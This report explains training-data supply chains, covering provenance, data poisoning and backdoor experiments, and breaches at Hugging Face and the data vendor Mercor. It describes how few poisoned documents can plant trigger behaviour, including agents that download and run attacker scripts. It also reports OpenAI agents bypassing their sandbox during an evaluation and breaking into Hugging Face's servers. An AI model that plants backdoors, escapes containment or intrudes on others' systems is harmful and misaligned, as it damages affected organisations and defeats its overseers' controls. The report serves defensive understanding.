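# Training-data supply chains: provenance, synthetic data and trust in upstream sources

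## Where does training data come from, and who handles it on the way?

Training data is the material a machine-learning model learns from, such as text, computer code, images, recorded conversations and worked answers to questions. A large language model needs trillions of words of it, more than any developer can write, so developers copy text from the web, download published datasets, pay companies for written or labelled examples, and increasingly have other models write examples. The training-data supply chain is the whole route this material takes to whoever trains a model. An upstream source is any person, organisation, website or model that supplies data along that route, directly or indirectly.

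In joint guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain warned that third-party data may be wrong, either by accident or on purpose. These errors can affect the models trained on that data, and then any further models that developers build on those.

### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of text gives the model its command of language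 and most of its knowledge. Nobody has to label the text beforehand, so developers can use ordinary web pages.

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six models with openly released data, gives current figures for training data. The team pretrained four of the six on the same 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data were synthetic, meaning that a model or simulator generated them. In the next stage, which developers call mid-training, the team continued the same next-token training on about 1.9 trillion carefully chosen tokens, including long documents and logs of software agents at work.

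Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller, chosen dataset. Typically each record pairs a request with a good answer, and the model learns to produce similar answers.

Reinforcement learning uses tasks more than texts. The model attempts a task, such as finding a fact with a search engine or repairing a program in an isolated test environment. A scoring program or a human judge rates the result, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The upstream material therefore includes the tasks, environments and scoring programs, and a change to a scoring program can alter what the model learns even if the text stays the same. Developers order these later stages differently. The largest K2 model went through reinforcement learning before a final round of fine-tuning, whereas *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists fine-tuning,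 then training on pairs of a better and a worse answer, then reinforcement learning.

The amount of data shrinks sharply from one training stage to the next. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of creativity that fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the data behind the model as 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, most of it from the web, 100 billion in mid-training, and about 2.15 million examples in the fine-tuning mixture. A vendor who supplied 10,000 of those examples would account for roughly half a per cent of the fine-tuning set, but the same 10,000 records, at 500 tokens each, would make up less than a millionth of the pretraining data.

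### Five kinds of source

Most pretraining text comes from web crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Common Crawl is the best-known public archive of these pages. Other groups filter crawled text into corpora ready for training. FineWeb, one of the largest, holds up to 15 trillion tokens in 44 terabytes, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where language models' data comes from. Some web datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time.

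Anyone with an account can upload datasets and models to public repositories such as Hugging Face. Many of the datasets recombine older ones, and their terms of use can be hard to establish. Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets and, as Hohensinner and colleagues report, drew attention to public datasets whose makers had specified no licence.

Companies that sell human-made data hire specialists, contractors or workers on crowdsourcing platforms to write answers, label records or rank answers. The quality of the data depends on who the workers were, which version of the instructions they had, and how the company settled disagreements between them, but the finished file seldom includes these details. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, classes such services as a "grey zone", where control and accountability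 are unclear, because outsourcing can obscure the source and quality of the data and make later errors hard to trace.

Synthetic-data services sell records generated by a model or simulator. Their customers depend on both the service and the model it used, which it may rent from another company. A developer can instead run a generator in-house, as the K2 Team did. The developer then controls the instructions and filters, but learns nothing about the generator's training data unless it trained the generator too. Hohensinner and colleagues see this as adding a second layer of unknown sources to the one the developer already had.

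Organisations that use AI systems tend to know little about where the training data came from or who handled it. In a survey that Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre ran before a workshop, 78 per cent of respondents said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so the figure represents about 14 people, who were already interested enough in the subject to attend.

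### One record on its way to a model

An invented example shows how the information is lost. A member of a gardening forum asks how much lime to spread on acid soil. Another member answers with a figure ten times too high, and a third corrects it two days later.

The crawler happens to visit on the first day. It stores the page, the address and the time of the visit, so the correction never enters the archive. A corpus maker then extracts the text. This rightly removes menus and adverts, but it may also remove the user names, the dates and the vote count that had marked the answer as a bad one. Software removes duplicates next. If an advertising site had copied the thread, the software may keep the copy and discard the original, leaving an address on file that points to the wrong website. *Dolma* (2024) describes its open corpus of three trillion tokens as ill-suited to anyone who wants to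 consume the original content, because processing transformed that content in so many ways.

The next handler gives the passage to a model with an instruction to turn it into a question and a clear answer. The result is a tidy paragraph on liming soil that contains the wrong figure and may include a sentence on earthworms that the model added. The wording doesn't show which parts came from the forum and which came from the model. Nobody can trace them later unless somebody stored the original passage, the instruction and the model's version with the new text. A vendor then samples this record, along with thousands of others, into a fine-tuning set called something like "home and garden instructions".

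| Where the record is | Who can change it there | What a buyer of the final set can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, its users, anyone who buys the domain after it lapses | Today's version of the page, if the buyer knows the address |
| Crawl | The crawl's operator, through the rules on what to fetch and keep | The capture itself, if the archive is public and the address survived |
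| Filtered corpus | The corpus maker and whoever writes the filters | The corpus's name, sometimes its code |
| Model-written version | Whoever writes the instructions or controls the generator | The new text, and the generator's name if the seller gives it |
| Fine-tuning set | The vendor, its contractors, anyone with access to the repository account | The finished file and its description |

Many of the changes made to data along this route are not malicious. A data supplier may change its cleaning procedure, or a crawling service may change how it removes duplicates, so the next download differs from the last. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that such changes enter the customer's dataset unnoticed unless the customer's software records the state of the source at the time of download.

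Careful developers record part of their data's provenance. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes a composition table for its 100-billion-token mid-training mix, which labels components as new synthetic data, recreations of existing datasets, reused earlier data, or lightly filtered outside data. For example, 5.62 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics recreate someone else's dataset, and 5 billion tokens of instructions come from a pool the institute had introduced before. Readers have to find older documentation for that pool's history, and because the table lists only whole datasets, they can't use it to trace text back to a particular forum thread.

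Someone who acquires a finished model sees less of its training data than a buyer of data would. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining information, and the average release met 8.9. Of the 27 releases that offered the weights but limited access to training code and data, 23 gave the size of the dataset, but only five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave their proportions, while later Llama reports describe the sources more broadly. Even a named source such as "Common Crawl" doesn't tell readers which pages the developer selected or what it did to them. A missed criterion is evidence of a gap in the published documents, but the developer may hold better records internally.

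### Terms for the record and for the faults

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and under what terms. Lineage is the chain of datasets and transformations that produced a dataset. For the lime paragraph, provenance would include the forum, the capture date and the licence. Its lineage would run from the archived page through the filtered corpus and the model's rewriting to the vendor's set. Hohensinner and colleagues say it is a mistake to use the two words interchangeably, as people often do, because provenance concerns origin and creation while lineage concerns change over time.

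Contamination is unwanted content in training data, whether accidental or deliberate. (Many machine-learning papers use the word more narrowly, for test questions that have leaked into the training set and inflate a model's scores.) Data poisoning is deliberate contamination meant to change how the trained model behaves. The wrong lime figure is contamination, and it would also be poisoning if a rival seed company had planted the same text to discredit a gardening assistant. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests miss it because the model performs normally without the trigger.

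### Unchanged, truly sourced, fit to use

When a supplier says its data is trustworthy, it may mean that the file hasn't changed since the supplier released it, that the stated source is the true one, or that the content is fit to train on. Good evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

A customer can check the file by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of the file changes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that agencies from seven other countries joined, cautions that this check confirms only that the file matches the source's copy and cannot detect anything done before publication. The vendor's lime paragraph would therefore pass the check.

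Evidence that a file is intact doesn't show that its stated source is the true one, which takes different evidence. Suppose a vendor says agronomists wrote the answers in its dataset, but one contractor pasted his from a chatbot. The file arrives intact, perhaps with a valid signature from the vendor, but the description is false, even though the vendor may believe it.

Fitness is the hardest to establish, because content can come unaltered from the stated source and still be wrong, private, unlicensed or poisoned. The NSA guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed information attached to a media file about its origin and edits, but notes that they cannot establish whether the content is true. It also advises customers to require a certificate that a dataset is free from *known* compromised data, which covers only what the supplier knows about. Fitness also depends on how the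 data is used. A forum full of bad advice and angry corrections may be useful in pretraining, where the model learns how people write and argue, but harmful in fine-tuning, where every answer is an example to copy. The questions can even conflict, as when a volunteer corrects the lime figure, which makes the file fitter but causes it to fail its hash check.

### How far software security carries over

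Software companies have spent years on a related problem, since nearly every program contains components that its developers did not write, and part of what they learned applies directly to training data. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, finds that existing standards for access control, monitoring and encryption would deal with many of the risks to AI data. These controls keep thieves out and stop intruders from editing stored datasets. He names poisoning and backdoors as the exceptions. A poisoned web page, for example, gets past these controls because an authorised program downloads it, and encrypting the stored copy does not remove the poison.

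The analogy with software is weakest at review. A programmer who distrusts a component can read its source code and work out what each instruction does. Anyone with access to a dataset can read it too, and will find gibberish, insults and some errors. But a training record contains no instructions to trace. Its effect depends on the other records, the base model and the training procedure, and exists only once training has run. Cesarano and Monperrus make the same distinction between artifacts such as scripts, whose behaviour a reviewer can infer from their contents, and trained models, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection.

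Software security also relies on reproducible builds. An independent party compiles the same source code again, and if the result differs by a single bit, someone may have tampered with the original. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends doing the same for models by obtaining the components and build instructions, producing the model and comparing checksums. Cesarano and Monperrus hold that this cannot work for training, because tiny variations in how processors schedule and round their calculations accumulate over millions of steps, so two honest runs of the same procedure produce different weights. Their objection looks decisive for large models. The K2 Team has released 21.6 terabytes of training data with its code and intermediate checkpoints, but an outsider with enough money to repeat the work still shouldn't expect a matching hash. The Centre's advice remains useful for the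 predictable steps. Anyone with the raw crawl and the filtering program can run the filter again and compare the output. Rewriting by a model is usually harder to reproduce, because the model's word choices are partly random.

Software comes with a list of the packages it depends on, which a program can read and check, but datasets seldom have one. Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that software derives from a single parent at each step, whereas a model may descend from several datasets and several other models. This understates how many sources software has, since their own count found 11,508 packages behind 48 open-source projects.

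The remaining difficulty is that faulty data can go unnoticed for months. An incompatible software component often triggers an immediate error message that shows where the problem is. Faulty data produces no error during download or training, and the finished model still gives plausible answers. A buyer who accepted the garden set in spring might first hear of the lime figure from a customer in autumn, after the developer has mixed the set with a dozen others and discarded the vendor's original file.

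## How much tampered data does it take to change a model?

To change what a model does, an attacker has to get tampered data into a dataset that a developer will use, and get enough of it in to have an effect. Research on poisoning long assumed that the attacker had access to the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could tamper with the large datasets then in use.

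### Changed links and timed snapshots

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy. Domain names are rented, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and serve a different picture to everyone who later uses the list.

Carlini and colleagues checked ten of these datasets in 2022. Depending on the dataset, between 0.29 and 6.48 per cent of the images were on expired domains, and the share was highest in the oldest datasets. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of any of the ten. In LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought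 for under $1,000.

The team bought a few domains from each list and logged the requests, without sending any pictures back. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. To test whether so few images could affect a model, they trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 altered pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. The attack made the model mislabel the chosen target image 60 per cent of the time.

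An attacker has much less time on Wikipedia, where volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Each snapshot started on a fixed day and copied the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. A bad edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page. The team estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could have got bad edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2 per cent. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

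Six of the image datasets have since published image hashes so that a downloader can reject altered pictures, and the team added this check as an option to the most widely used download program. Three large lists released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the team proposed taking the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that trusted moderators' corrections could be included. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the schedule.

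### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, controlling 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was enough to plant several kinds of behaviour. If the required percentage stays the same as datasets grow, large datasets are hard to poison, because 0.1 per cent of a few trillion tokens is more text than most attackers could place.

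Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its dataset grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

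Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which is roughly how badly a language model predicts a piece of text, so nonsense scores high. They judged that text had visibly broken down if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at all four model sizes, but 100 documents were not enough.

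The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that amount shrinks by a factor of more than 20 between the smallest and the largest model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents an attacker would need for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% (1 token in 29,000) | about 7,000 |
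| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% (1 in 95,000) | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% (1 in 333,000) | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% (1 in 619,000) | about 155,000 |

If the effect had depended on the share of tampered documents in the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 of them to match the effect of 250 on the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the smaller share.

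Current datasets are far larger still. In the K2 Team's 22 trillion pretraining tokens, 250 such documents would account for one token in 52 million, a concentration about 85 times lower than the lowest in the table. The experiment makes it unlikely that the threshold rises in proportion to the size of the dataset, but it is an extrapolation to say that 250 documents would still be enough at this concentration.

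### Count or percentage

Souly and colleagues checked the finding in other settings. They took a half-trained open model of 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poison rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, almost regardless of how much clean text came between them. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

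Fine-tuning experiments in *SilentCall* (2026) support the same conclusion. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, to see when the model would acquire a hidden habit of misusing its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the habit, even when those examples made up nearly half the dataset, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned examples.

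Figures collected for another purpose also show similar amounts of poison having similar effects, even though its share of the training data differed tenfold. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained five models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing small amounts of praise for one company over its rival. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01 per cent, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points. A model with 709 million parameters was trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.001 per cent, and its preference rose by 11.1 points.

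The percentage of poisoned data still matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained Olmo-type models with a controlled share of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse each became at predicting clean text. The damage, Δ, followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Simple theory gives *a* = 2. Training brings a model's parameters close to a point where error is lowest, and a little poison shifts them by a distance proportional to ε. Near a smooth minimum, error grows with the square of that distance, so halving the poison would quarter the damage. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length.

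To explain this, Halder and colleagues analysed a much simpler system that they could solve exactly, a form of linear regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The procedure limits how much any one example can affect the result. A looser limit keeps more of the useful extremes but gives poisoned examples more influence, and balancing the two produces a fractional exponent. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) if the number of examples keeps pace with the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/*q* if examples far outnumber parameters, where *q* is higher when extreme examples are rarer. For *q* = 4 the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so removing 99 per cent of the poison would reduce the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second. Halder and colleagues present the extension from regression to language models as a hypothesis.

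The theory is consistent with the 250-document result because it concerns average performance on clean text, whereas Souly and colleagues measured the response to one trigger. Clean text can outweigh random errors, but it almost never contains the trigger, so the model learns nothing from it about how to respond to the trigger. The number of bad documents is therefore the better guide to the risk of a targeted backdoor, while their share of the corpus is more useful to a developer worried about generally dirty data.

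### More harmful behaviour

The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' 250-document result made models produce gibberish, which is about the mildest thing a backdoor could do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result does not prove that so few documents could teach a leading model to steal data, a more complicated behaviour in a much larger system. Souly and colleagues also left open whether complex behaviour needs more examples.

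An experiment published in October 2026 suggests that poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data can be enough to plant a harmful behaviour in an agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, then turned each into an agent. They poisoned only the pretraining data. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's script. In one version, the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which a user's own request might include.

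With that trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test requests. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the attack look more effective, though the team argue that an agent in real use would meet the trigger many times. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols hidden in material the agent was reading, the figure was 10.5 per cent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

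The 0.1 per cent rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare-string trigger, in single runs. At 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of requests. Those documents were short and totalled roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in a model three times the size. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues measured the behaviour after several further stages of training, but it gives little reason to expect that 250 documents would reliably produce this kind of attack. The experiment also can't show whether the number of tampered documents or their share of the training data matters here, since all three models were trained on the same amount of text.

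At the other extreme, *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that ten poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 produced the planted behaviour 38.8 per cent of the time on average across 12 models. The attack biased answers on one writing task, for instance by making the model mention a chosen name. One contractor at a data vendor could easily add ten examples. The number needed ranges from ten to many thousands, depending on the behaviour, the stage of training and how reliable the attacker wants the result to be.

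### Whether later training removes the behaviour

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining might remove the effects of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues state that they did not test whether these effects survive realistic later training, although others, including Hu and colleagues, sometimes cite them as having shown that they do. When Souly's team continued pretraining on clean text after planting the language-switch backdoor, it slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

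*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested whether behaviours planted through poisoned data survive safety training, and most of them did. A trigger that made the model produce gibberish still worked when only 0.001 per cent of the pre-training data was poisoned. The exception was jailbreaking, in which the trigger makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. Safety training removed this behaviour, perhaps because it directly trains the model to refuse such requests.

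Hu and colleagues found that the planted behaviour weakened very little with further training. Their 4-billion-parameter agent showed it at a rate of 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before fine-tuning because the base model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Clean training taught it that format, which allowed the planted behaviour to appear.

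The evidence on model size conflicts. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack grew stronger with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 at 1.7 billion and 92.7 at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues saw the reverse after fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift in company preference, whereas the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. At 1.3 billion parameters, a shift of 19 points in the base model shrank to 2.6. The difference may come from the trigger. A general preference shows in every answer on the subject, so training that changes the model's answers can change the preference too. A behaviour that needs a trigger does not appear during clean training, so nothing corrects it. If so, larger models would be harder to bias by mass publication but no harder to backdoor, though the models tested are too small to settle this for leading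 models.

A developer who suspects a backdoor can't be sure of removing it with further training. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on hidden behaviour in AI models from 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods the programme tried reduced the threat, but defenders could not be certain that the model was clean.

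### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training set, but a real attacker's text would first have to get through crawling, text extraction and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely text posted in public comment sections is to get through. They replaced real comments with planted ones in saved pages from Common Crawl, so that nothing went onto a live site.

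Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Filters for format, language and quality, taken from the open pipeline behind Olmo 3's web data, then let through 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13 per cent, or about one page in 750. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the final corpus, and the paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. Among pages that do, about 4 per cent came through, so extraction and filtering block less than the overall figure implies.

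The estimate could be too high or too low. Saved pages don't show how a site defends against automated posting, so an attacker may be able to post on fewer pages than were counted. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than the one tested. The figure of 250 also comes from Souly and colleagues' tests with long documents that ended in random tokens, whereas the planted comments averaged 37.5 words of readable English. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would produce a backdoor, or that documents ending in gibberish would pass the same filters as easily as the comments.

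Many developers now prepare web text by having a model rewrite it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, since a paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning but not its odd wording. Poisoning through advertisements failed because their text never appeared in what the crawler extracted.

In Hu and colleagues' tests of the rare-string trigger, using 90 per cent less poison lowered the attack's success from 20.0 to 0.8 per cent of requests, though these were single runs. An imperfect filter can therefore be useful when a behaviour needs many poisoned documents, although Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all of them. It helps much less when 250 documents are enough, because an attacker who expects to lose nine in ten can publish 2,500. The most effective documents in the agent experiment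 also looked like ordinary technical writing, with no copied chat format for a filter to recognise. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet its outside data fully.

### Real attempts and mass publishing

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought expired domains to poison an image dataset and found none. One domain had a new owner and was serving different pictures, but that owner was a speculator showing advertisements. The search covered only two datasets and one poisoning method, so it provides little evidence about text.

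Concern about tampered text has centred on mass publishing. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin news in many languages. Its output is huge but it has few readers, so some people suspect that it publishes partly for AI systems. A chatbot repeating one of its claims does not necessarily confirm this, because the claim can get into an answer in two different ways.

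Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. An article published that morning can appear in an answer by the afternoon, with no change to the model's weights. The operator can stop this by blocking the site from its search results. An article in the training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it and releases that model, perhaps many months later, but the effect can then outlast the website. A citation to the site in an answer is evidence of live search. To look for an effect of training, a tester has to switch search off and, ideally, compare the model with an earlier version whose data predates the articles. Even then, the model may have learned the same claim from a state broadcaster or from a newspaper debunking it.

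The company-preference experiment is the closest controlled test of what such publishing could do through training. At a poison rate of 0.001 per cent, it moved the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 11.2 points, and 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning. Reaching even that rate in a corpus of 22 trillion tokens would take 220 million tokens of planted text that survived filtering. If a network posted identical articles on hundreds of sites, deduplication software would remove many of them, though translations and rewritten versions would be harder to catch. A publisher would have a better chance with an obscure subject or a language with little text online, where, as Graf and colleagues warn, planted material can more easily make up a large part of the training data.

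## What has gone wrong at data repositories and data vendors?

Most of the evidence on poisoned training data comes from experiments. The failures that repositories and vendors have reported so far are of other kinds. Some are failures of integrity, meaning that data or software was altered, or of authenticity, meaning that data did not come from its stated source. Others are failures of confidentiality, in which people obtained data they had no right to see.

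### A dataset that ran code

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face through a dataset. Training records contain no code, but the files that come with them may. Because datasets come in many formats, some include a small program, called a loader, that reads the files for other software. A repository that runs these loaders on its own servers may be running code written by strangers.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software. One was a loader of this kind, and the other was a template injection, in which software treats text in a configuration file as an instruction instead of a setting. The code ran on a machine that processes datasets. From there the intruder took control of the underlying server, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems, and used them to move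 into several internal groups of servers over a weekend. The intruder proved to be OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation.

When Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, it had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It had also checked its published software packages and found them clean. It was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

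Later reports revealed more damage. Hugging Face published a second report on 27 July, covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing content. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the actions failed and that the agents launched the attack from a service that a customer of another company, Modal Labs, had left unsecured and open to the public. OpenAI released its own technical report in late August. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).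 OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The incident breached confidentiality and also the integrity of Hugging Face's servers, because an outsider's code ran on them. Nobody has reported a change to a public dataset, but that finding depends on how complete the logs are, and Hugging Face says the actions it counted are those it was able to recover. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder may still have had the access to publish an unauthorised package, even though none was found.

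Tampering still seems unlikely. The agents were trying to do well on a test and had no evident reason to alter public data. Forlini also quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services was set only to simulate its result. Anyone who recorded a dataset's hash before 9 July can find out whether the dataset was altered by downloading it again and comparing hashes.

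This kind of attack needs far less than poisoning does, because one dataset was enough and nobody had to train a model on it. Filters for bad text would not have helped, since the harm was done as soon as the software opened the files. Hugging Face says it has closed both weaknesses. A developer who downloads datasets and runs their loaders takes the same risk on its own machines, and can reduce it by opening the datasets on a computer that holds no credentials.

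### A vendor breached through its software

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI laboratories. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. Attackers reached Mercor in March 2026 through two pieces of third-party software.

The attackers started with Trivy, a program that scans software for known security flaws. According to Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026), in late February they used a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system to extract a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March, but on 19 March the attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of the scanner.

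The next link was LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services from many companies. Its developers ran Trivy in the automated process that tests and publishes new versions. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three mistakes in that process. It didn't pin Trivy to a particular version, so it could pick up a new, malicious release. All the steps ran in one shared environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which Dholakia and Jaff believe the malicious scanner read. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index that distributes Python packages, also traces the malicious LiteLLM releases to a token exposed through Trivy.

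On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords, keys and files from the computers that installed them. Because the credentials were genuine, these versions would have passed a check that they came from LiteLLM's usual account. Dholakia and Jaff say the versions were available for about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours, and that LiteLLM is usually downloaded 3.4 million times a day. At that rate, users would have downloaded the library about 94,000 times in 40 minutes or 425,000 times in three hours, although many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions.

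Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The security firm CloudSEK later estimated that the attack had exposed 2,500 organisations. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that this figure still needs independent verification.

The last step of the attack is the least clear. Security researchers attribute the malicious packages to a group called TeamPCP, but an older extortion gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that nobody had explained how Lapsus$ got it, though researchers at the security firm Wiz thought the two groups had begun to work together. Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that its investigation had ended, but didn't describe how the intruders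 got from stolen credentials to stored data.

Claims about what the intruders took differ widely in how well anyone has supported them:

| Claim | Who makes it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The malicious LiteLLM versions affected Mercor | Mercor | LiteLLM and PyPI confirm the malicious versions |
| The thieves took about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and some 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Lapsus$, then press reports and lawsuits | Lapsus$ published samples, but Mercor has not confirmed the total |
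| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people | A class-action complaint | Mercor says "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected |
| The breach revealed how AI laboratories train their models | Press reports, as a possibility | Mercor says the effect on customer information was "very limited" |
| All frontier laboratories have since increased their work with Mercor | Mercor | Mercor gives no names or figures |

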